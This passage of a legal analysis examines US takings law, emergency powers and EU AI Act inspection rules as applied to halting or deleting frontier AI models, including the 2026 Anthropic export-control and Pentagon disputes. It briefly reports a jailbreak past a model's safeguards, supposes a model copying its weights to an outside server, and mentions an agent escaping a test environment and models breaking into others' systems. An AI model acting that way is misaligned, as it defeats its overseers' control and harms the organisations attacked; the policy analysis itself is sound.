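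But this rule might not help a developer if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act. If an official halted a model over an imminent catastrophic risk without using section 8, Congress would have clearly forbidden the order, so the developer would have an excellent case for an injunction but a poor one for compensation.

The majority also held that the landlords had described a physical taking, because the ban made them house people they wanted to remove, and compared this with the access for union organisers in *Cedar Point*. This part of the ruling would help a developer much less against a halt, which doesn't force it to let anyone use its property. It would help more if the government ordered the developer to keep serving hospitals that had stopped paying during an epidemic.

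In June 2025, the Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). Judge Dyk objected that more than a century of Supreme Court decisions had required officials to have actual legal authority before the government owed compensation. Judge Chen thought the majority was right but wanted the Supreme Court to settle the question. The Supreme Court did not do so because the government let its deadline for seeking review pass in November (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*).

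*Darby* now covers 2,633 claims, and the two sides are negotiating a settlement, according to Multifamily Dive. The landlords once sought $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expects about $1 billion. A tenant advocate responds that landlords also benefited from $46.5 billion in federal rental aid (Casey 2026, *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID*). The landlords sued in July 2021, so an AI developer that relied on *Darby* could easily wait five years for its money.

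The ruling doesn't bind courts that hear claims against states and cities. Landlords who had sued over a local eviction ban in Los Angeles told the Supreme Court that their case would have survived under *Darby*, according to the property-law blog inversecondemnation, but the Court declined to hear it.

### How much value the owner must lose

Courts would judge most halts under the Penn Central test. In the original case, New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably.

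Owners usually need to show a very large loss in property value, though no fixed percentage decides these cases. In 2011, the Federal Circuit said it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value. The Court of Federal Claims said in 2001 that it had generally relied on losses well above 85% to find a taking. Owners have sometimes won with smaller losses than that, and courts in older cases rejected claims involving larger ones.

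| Property | What the government did | Loss of value | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas brewery (1887) | Banned alcoholic drinks | 75% | No |
| Los Angeles brickyard (1915) | Banned brickmaking in the area | 92.5% | No |
| Virginia turkey flock (1990) | Restricted sales because of bird flu | 77% | Yes |
| Florida limestone land (1999) | Refused a permit to mine wetlands | 73% | Yes |

*Yancey v. United States* is especially useful to an AI developer because it concerned personal property and a public health measure. The turkeys were healthy, but the quarantine stopped the farmers from selling eggs for hatching, so they sold the flock for slaughter.

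### A 19-day halt

At $20 million a day in lost earnings, a 19-day halt would cost the hypothetical developer $380 million, or 3.8% of its $10 billion value. If a court compared the loss only with the $1 billion spent on training, it would be 38%, still less than half. The halt would have to last 250 days for the lost earnings to reach half the company's value.

The developer's best argument is that it lost the entire use of its model for those 19 days. The Supreme Court rejected that way of measuring a loss in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which concerned building freezes around Lake Tahoe that lasted 32 months in total. Courts have to consider the property's whole life, including the time after the restriction ends, so the developer would very likely lose.

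A developer also has to prove that the order caused its loss. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic said this forced it to take the models down for everyone (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). If a company in that position sought compensation, the government could argue that shutting out American customers was the company's own decision. The company would need to show that it couldn't quickly separate American users from foreign ones. In the gold-mine litigation, the trial court dismissed the claims of three companies that hadn't shown they could have kept operating without the order.

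### A permanent ban

Suppose Congress permanently bans the model, leaving the developer with chips, staff and research worth $3 billion. The company would lose $7 billion, or 70% of its value. That is more than half but slightly less than the losses in the turkey and limestone cases, so a court would probably decide the claim on the other two Penn Central factors.

The developer could argue that a shutdown would upset its expectations, because it invested $1 billion in a lawful product that needed no licence. The government would answer that everyone building powerful AI knew regulation was likely. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the total-loss rule for land in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), but it also said owners of personal property should expect that new rules could make their goods worthless, at least if those goods are useful only for sale.

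Once granted, a licence could help the developer claim compensation. *Investment-Backed Expectations* explains that most courts protect a landowner who spends money in reliance on a building permit, but not one who builds without a permit. If a regulator tested the developer's model, approved it and then banned it without new evidence of danger, the developer would have a much stronger claim than Allied-General did.

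The character of the government's act would depend largely on the evidence of danger. The developer's best argument is that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people pay for something that benefits everyone. It would compare itself to the turkey farmers, who had done nothing wrong. The government would point to a 2009 decision against an egg farm that couldn't sell table eggs from flocks with salmonella. The government would probably win if tests showed that the banned model itself gave attackers substantial help, but the developer would have a reasonable chance if the ban was based on what similar models might do.

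### An order to delete the weights

A developer has its best claim to compensation when the government orders it to delete the weights, because it loses the property itself. The best guide is a set of cases about bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill and wound concertgoers in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department classified the devices as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in.

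The owners lost at first. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit majority held that they had never had a full right to keep the devices, because a federal statute already banned machine guns. Judge Wallach would instead have relied on the government's power to protect public safety (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns, which undermined the majority's reasoning. The Court of Federal Claims let a claim proceed in May 2025 (inversecondemnation, 2025). In June 2026, it held in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* that the ordered destruction could be a physical taking (inversecondemnation, 2026).

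No federal statute now limits ownership of model weights the way the machine-gun statute limited ownership of machine guns. The government therefore couldn't use the argument from *McCutchen* against a developer that had trained its model lawfully. It could if Congress first banned unlicensed training and a developer then trained a model anyway. Deletion could also be a lawful remedy for wrongdoing. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made a photo app company delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

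The government's best precedents involve property that it destroyed to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to the apple crop. Miller received $100 for the cost of removing his trees but nothing for their loss. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had burned oil depots in Manila before Japanese troops arrived. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the property was "destroyed, not appropriated for subsequent use" (quoted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*).

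The developer could distinguish both cases by offering a safe alternative to deletion. The cedars spread disease as long as they stood, and the Army couldn't move the depots. Encrypted weights on a disconnected machine harm nobody unless someone steals them. If a court could safely hold a sealed copy, as one did with the law professor's files in *Richman*, officials would struggle to show that they had to destroy the original. The government's case would be much stronger if spies had already broken into the developer's storage and were about to take the weights.

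If the developer won, the two sides would still disagree about what the weights were worth. Compensation normally covers the market value of the property taken and excludes other losses to the business. The government would suggest $1 billion, the cost of training the model, or less if training had become cheaper. The developer would argue for the price a buyer would have paid. If the model had stayed competitive for another year, it would have brought in $7.3 billion. If running costs took half of that, a buyer might have paid up to $3.65 billion.

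The government could also argue that a model nobody may legally run would sell for little. Courts ignore a fall in value that the taking itself causes, so this argument fails if the ban and the deletion are part of the same decision. The argument is stronger if a valid ban had already been in force for a year when officials ordered the deletion, because the weights would then have lost most of their value for a reason that didn't require compensation.

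## Emergency and national-security powers

Officials who want to inspect or stop a model quickly may invoke emergency powers. The phrase can mean extra authority that a statute gives the executive branch, the President's own authority under the Constitution, or an exception that lets officials act without a warrant in urgent circumstances.

Officials acting under a statute can do only what Congress has allowed. Some statutes require the President to declare a national emergency first. Others don't, including the export-control statute that the government probably used against Anthropic in June 2026. Without a statute, the President has to rely on a constitutional role, such as commander-in-chief, and Congress can often limit what that role permits.

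Exigent circumstances, meaning emergencies that require immediate action, make a search or seizure without a warrant reasonable only while the danger lasts. They don't give officials any power to regulate. Firefighters can enter a burning data centre without a warrant, for example, but the city would need separate legal authority to license AI models.

An emergency alone gives the government no authority it didn't already have. The Supreme Court said that "emergency does not create power" in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), although it upheld a Minnesota law that allowed foreclosures to be delayed during the Depression.

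### The President's own authority

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on how far a President can act alone. When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised this, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to grant such a power. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

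Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

1. The President acts with Congress's express or implied permission. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on the circumstances.
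3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He then wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

If the President ordered the hypothetical developer to switch off its model and cited no statute, he would argue that the order belonged in the second category, because Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The developer would argue that it belonged in the third, because Congress has passed several statutes on national-security threats and attached conditions to each. The developer's argument would be much stronger if Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which would make the bill's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

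Neither Congress's permission nor a claim of national security removes the developer's constitutional rights. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Nixon administration tapped phone calls without a warrant while investigating domestic radicals, one of whom was accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the President needed a warrant. It did not decide what he could do about foreign powers and their agents. But an American AI company doesn't become a foreign agent because foreign hackers use its model.

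### What the main statutes allow

| Statute | Can officials compel inspection? | Can they stop a model? | What review remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, of records and controlled items | Yes, for foreign users, which may in practice mean everyone | Claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, of records, premises and property | Only indirectly, by giving other work priority | A hearing when officials ask a court to enforce a demand; constitutional and statutory claims |
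| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Records and reports only | Yes, if a foreign interest is involved | Suits against the agency, in which the judge may see secret evidence |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No | Possibly, by closing communications facilities | Constitutional and statutory claims; compensation if the government takes control |
| Supply-chain statutes | No | No, they only exclude a supplier from certain government work | An appeals court or trial court, depending on the statute |

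The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the most useful of these statutes to a government that wants a hosted model offline today. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the President doesn't have to declare an emergency. Companies can normally ask a judge to set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary, but Congress ruled out that claim for most export-control decisions. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few companies would ignore a letter while challenging it in court.

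The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, has the broadest inspection clause. Section 705 lets the President demand information and inspect a company's records, premises and property. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified section 705 as the order's main legal basis. Critics said the act was about production, not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues found that argument dubious. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

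An inspection under section 705 of the Defense Production Act has to help officials administer or enforce the act. A survey of whether AI developers could meet military demand fits that purpose better than a general safety inspection. Under *Barlow's*, officials with a statutory right to inspect still need a warrant if the developer refuses entry. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, but the powers in section 705 continue for two years after the act lapses.

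The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a model. Officials could give military work priority on the developer's chips, much as the wartime gold-mine order tried to move miners to copper mining, but the act contains no clear power to ban a dangerous product.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that his power to "regulate" imports under the act does not include tariffs. He can still prohibit transactions, so the ruling wouldn't help a developer that he ordered to cut off its foreign customers. It would help a developer challenge a licensing system for domestic models that he based on the act's general wording.

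The act also exempts most imports and exports of information. Federal trial courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first restrictions on TikTok. A developer would argue that a model's answers are information too. In California, the developer could add a Fourth Amendment claim. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2012 that the Treasury should have got a warrant before it froze the assets of an Oregon charity accused of supporting terrorism. An order that barred every use of a model's weights would be rather like that freeze.

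Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (often cited by lawyers as section 606, its number in the US Code) lets the President close radio stations and some other devices that emit radio waves in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought that "devices" might include computers and servers but considered this use unlikely. The text is also an obstacle, because it covers only devices that could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Another clause lets the President close facilities for wire communication, which might include a data centre's network connections, but only during a war or threat of war.

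### Urgent entry without a warrant

*Camara*, the housing inspection case, let officials inspect without a warrant in a real emergency. *Michigan v. Tyler*, the furniture-shop case, shows how long that permission lasts. The Supreme Court held that firefighters could enter the burning shop and that investigators could stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. They left at about four in the morning because of smoke and darkness, and the Court treated their return after daybreak as part of the same entry. It did not excuse visits that investigators made weeks later without a warrant or consent.

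An AI emergency would have to be nearly as immediate. If officials learned that the hypothetical developer's model was copying its weights to an outside server, and nobody at the company answered the phone, they could enter the data centre without a warrant and disconnect the model. They would have a much weaker case if the model had merely failed a safety test, because they would have time to seek a warrant, which a judge can sometimes issue in 15 minutes.

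Officials could not use the same entry to read every file or take a permanent copy of the weights. If they feared that someone would delete the logs, they could probably keep staff away from the machines while they applied for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed police who feared that a man would destroy evidence to stop him, for two hours, from entering his home alone. If the developer had to take its model offline for two hours, it would lose about $1.7 million, far less than in a halt of several days.

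### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. Rozenshtein reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

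Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Such an order can cost a developer several times more if it can't tell its users apart. If 30% of the hypothetical developer's earnings came from foreign nationals, cutting off only those users would cost it $6 million a day, while a complete shutdown would cost $20 million. The government would still say it had ordered only the smaller restriction.

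The government didn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce has often sent "is informed" letters to firms exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Just Security considered the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because earlier letters normally concerned particular buyers.

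#### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after researchers, reportedly at Amazon, got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that the government already knew about the vulnerabilities and that other public models could also find them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

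The two sides also disagreed about what officials had told the company. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government presented its evidence verbally, and that Anthropic denied receiving details of a jailbreak that produced a harmful result. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had an informal chance to respond before the order, which would weaken a claim that it was denied a hearing. By Anthropic's account, it was asked to fix a problem that nobody had properly described.

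#### Whether remote access is an export

The order's legality depends partly on what the government says a foreign user receives. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- *The weights.* These fit export law best, because weights are technology that someone could send abroad. But users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. It might even keep out researchers whom the company needed to fix the flaw.
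- *Dangerous answers.* The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some hacking tools. A working exploit might qualify, but a recipe for soup wouldn't. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two.
- *Any use of the model.* This would support the whole order, but export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over a network.

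The Commerce Department's past advice weakens the broadest theory of its export-control authority. In 2009, it told a cloud company that providing computing capacity to foreign users was not itself an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Anthropic could have cited that bill as evidence that Congress had not yet granted the power to control such access. The government would have replied that a bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means.

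If remote access isn't an export, the order falls outside Jackson's first category. Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible, which seems right for dangerous answers and for the weights, but it is much more doubtful as applied to every conversation a foreign national might have with the model.

#### How the order ended

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 came back for about 100 vetted US institutions. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had installed a new filter that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, and a federal testing centre had checked it. Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to future frontier models before release, quickly share information about jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research.

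In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter included no criteria for doing so.

No court ruled on the order. A customer that wanted a ruling now, such as Legion LegalTech, would have to show that the dispute wasn't over. *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) would help it do so. The government had taken Yonas Fikre off the No Fly List and argued that his lawsuit was therefore moot. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. The government's position is harder here than in *Fikre* because Lutnick has an express right to reimpose the controls. The customer would still have to show that the order violated its own rights, or exceeded the statute in a way that the customer can ask a court to correct.

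### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic did get court rulings in an earlier dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In autumn 2025, the department asked to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

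On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Under Commerce's existing rules for priority orders, companies can normally refuse to supply something they don't sell, or to sell to a buyer who rejects their usual terms. Anthropic would have had a good argument on both grounds, though Commerce can direct a company to accept an order anyway.

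On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. Challenges under one statute, section 4713 of title 41, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case, in a federal trial court in San Francisco, challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

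Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She ruled mostly for the company on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

#### Speech

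Judge Lin held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's four-page risk memo said the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. She found that the government had not shown it would have done the same if the company had refused the contract terms quietly. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

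The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority reviewed only a procurement decision, while Judge Lin also reviewed a ban on all business with military contractors. That difference in scope doesn't fully explain the result, because both designations came from the same officials in the same dispute.

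#### Due process

Judge Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Officials therefore owed the company notice before acting, unless there was a real need for speed, which they had not shown. She thought earlier notice would have mattered. The memo cited the risk that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

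The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then gave it a fair chance to contest them. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. But five weeks earlier, in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, the same court had required the Pentagon to give notice before labelling a company a Chinese military company. Anthropic can use *Hesai* to argue that the Pentagon should have had to explain why it couldn't give notice first.

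#### Statutory authority

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin held that the section was aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier who openly refuses contract terms. She also faulted the Pentagon for not considering less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

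Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The D.C. Circuit held that this covers Claude because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. By that reasoning, an ordinary safety feature could make a supplier a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for basing important parts of its reading on a dictionary instead of on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

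Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude even for unrelated civilian work.

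Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim in San Francisco that the President had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes didn't show that the President had clearly exceeded his background authority. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory.

#### Where the cases stand

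The designation under section 4713 remains in force, but Judge Lin's ruling set aside the one under section 3252. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

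### What an emergency changes

An emergency mainly lets officials act first and hold the hearing later under the *Mathews* balancing test, but they need a specific reason for the hurry. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic for months and then set a deadline three days away, so it is hard to explain why the department couldn't also have sent its risk memo to the company.

An emergency can allow the government to act without a warrant, but only to do what the danger requires. It can also make compensation less likely, as it did for the gold-mine owners in *Central Eureka*. The government still normally has to pay if it takes over a business and runs it.

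Judges also defer more to officials' predictions about security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the harm to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against interference with military technology during an active conflict. A developer denied such a suspension may remain subject to an order for months, even if it later wins the case.

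Even where courts defer to officials, they still decide for themselves what a statute means and whether officials violated the Constitution. An emergency doesn't permit the government to punish a company for criticising it, or to put off a hearing indefinitely. Nor does danger give officials a power that only a statute can give them, which is why Truman lost the steel case.

### Two readings of 2026

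On one reading, constitutional rights barely slowed the government. The Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, kept one of them offline for everyone until it obtained new commitments, and never had to defend its order before a judge. People worried mainly about dangerous AI might find this reassuring.

This reading is right about the speed, but the June case is poor evidence of what courts would allow, because Anthropic negotiated and Commerce lifted the controls before any judge decided whether they were lawful. In March, Judge Lin acted in 17 days, helped by officials' social media posts announcing their motives. In June, the government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so a court would have had much less to examine at first.

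On the other reading, the lack of standards makes it easier for the government to use its power arbitrarily. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. Neither fact proves retaliation, but without published standards nobody could check whether the government was treating Anthropic's rivals the same way. In August, a group of senators asked the administration what standards it applied, which legal powers it meant to use and how a company could challenge a restriction.

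Maldonado proposes written notice, a chance to fix the flaw, deadlines and an appeal. She would also require officials, before restricting an American model, to show that people couldn't get the same capability from open-weight or foreign models. That requirement goes a little too far, because a hosted model may be easier for an attacker to use than its open-weight equivalent. The others would hinder the government very little if Congress allowed officials to act first when an attack was imminent.

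The second reading is more convincing. If the government had good evidence that a model was dangerous, published standards would put it in a stronger legal position than it was in June. It could point to Congress's permission, answer the complaint that officials had unlimited discretion, and show a judge that it had applied the same test to everyone.

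## Company rights against inspection in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, question the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks), test the model and order it off the market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Companies can object under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but they usually have to comply before a court rules on their objection.

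### The Commission's powers

Under *Article 91* of the European Commission's text, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, and its access can include source code. The office can do this if the developer's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

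In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal omits this condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

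The Act calls all of these "requests", but *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing them. The hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of $7.3 billion, so its maximum fine would be $219 million, or about 11 days' turnover.

The Commission could start using these powers on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for models on the market before August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged.

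The Omnibus added a power to inspect premises, in Article 75a. It covers AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. Officials can enter the provider's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93, which cover the models themselves, contain no power of entry, so officials need a reason to investigate the chatbot, not just its model, to enter an office.

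### The procedural rules of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates AI models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the servers that host it, including more access than the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. The Commission must specify the access it wants, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

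Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can then see most of the Commission's file. For measures such as a withdrawal, the Act applies *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), a rule from the EU's product safety law. The authority must state its exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

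The rule most open to challenge is the one on interim measures, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules only for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislature did not grant, especially since the EU's Digital Services Act grants a similar power expressly. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that in 1980 the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases. The developer's argument seems the better one if the Commission uses the rule to avoid the conditions in Article 93, but weak if the Commission meets those conditions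 anyway.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, summarising a Euronews report).

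Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a testing environment.

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request but can be fined for answering falsely. The Omnibus adopts the same distinction between simple and binding requests for information about AI systems. Article 91 does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer. A model developer that ignored such a request because of its title would therefore take a considerable risk.

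The Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation or a withdrawal yet. In September its spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

### Business premises

European law on inspections comes mostly from competition cases, in which officials arrive unannounced to look for evidence of a cartel. In January 1987, the German chemical company Hoechst refused to let European Commission officials in without a judge's warrant, and they did not get inside until April. The Commission fined Hoechst 1,000 European currency units a day for 55 days of refusal.

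Hoechst lost in the EU's Court of Justice in 1989. The Court held that the right to respect for the home didn't extend to business premises, but it recognised a more general protection against arbitrary or disproportionate interference. If a company resisted, the Commission had to follow national procedures for using force, but the national judge couldn't overrule the Commission's view that the inspection was needed.

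The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, went further in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). In 1985, French inspectors raided 56 companies at once, without a judge's permission, and took thousands of documents about road-building contracts. The court held that a company's offices can count as its "home" under the Convention, and that French law gave the companies too little protection against abuse.

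Six months later, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice took that ruling into account. A national judge asked to authorise force must check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the Commission to explain its suspicions in detail but can't demand the evidence in its file. The Omnibus copies these rules almost exactly for AI inspections.

The EU courts don't require a judge to approve every inspection in advance, as long as a court can fully review the facts and law afterwards. The same rule applies when officials inspect without entering a building. An order under Article 92 of the AI Act to open a model's servers to evaluators needs no judge's approval, although the evaluators may learn far more than the officials at Hoechst did.

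### How courts annul inspection orders

The Commission must say what it is looking for and already have reasonable grounds for its suspicion. Companies have won several cases on these points, though usually long after the inspection.

| Company | What went wrong | Result | Time from order to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexans (cables) | The order covered all electric cables, but the Commission had grounds to suspect a cartel only in high-voltage ones | Partly annulled, 2012 | Nearly 4 years |
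| Deutsche Bahn (railways) | Officials went into the first inspection already briefed on a second suspicion that the order didn't mention | Two later orders annulled, 2015 | About 4 years |
| HeidelbergCement (cement) | A very long list of questions came with only vague reasons | Request annulled, 2016 | 5 years |
| Casino and Intermarché (supermarkets) | The Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicion | Annulled, 2023 | 6 years |
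| Michelin (tyres) | The evidence didn't support the suspicion for part of the period | Partly annulled, 2025 | About 18 months |

If a court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission can't use the documents it found to prove an infringement. This seriously hinders an authority that wants to fine a cartel. It matters less to an AI regulator that mainly wants to find out whether a model is dangerous, because the engineers who tested the model will still know the answer.

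The Deutsche Bahn ruling limits how the AI Office can use its new power of entry. If the Office ordered an inspection about a chatbot's labelling but briefed its officials to look for evidence about the model's training, the developer could challenge the use of what they found. A request for information with hundreds of questions, whose only stated purpose was "checking compliance", would also be vulnerable to challenge under the reasoning in HeidelbergCement.

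### Questions that amount to a confession

Companies have slightly more protection against self-incrimination in the EU than in the United States, where the collective-entity rule denies them the privilege altogether. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a French chemical company objected to questions about price-fixing. The Court of Justice held that a company must hand over documents and answer factual questions even if this helps to prove the case against it. But the Commission can't make it give answers that admit an infringement, and the Court annulled the questions that required such answers.

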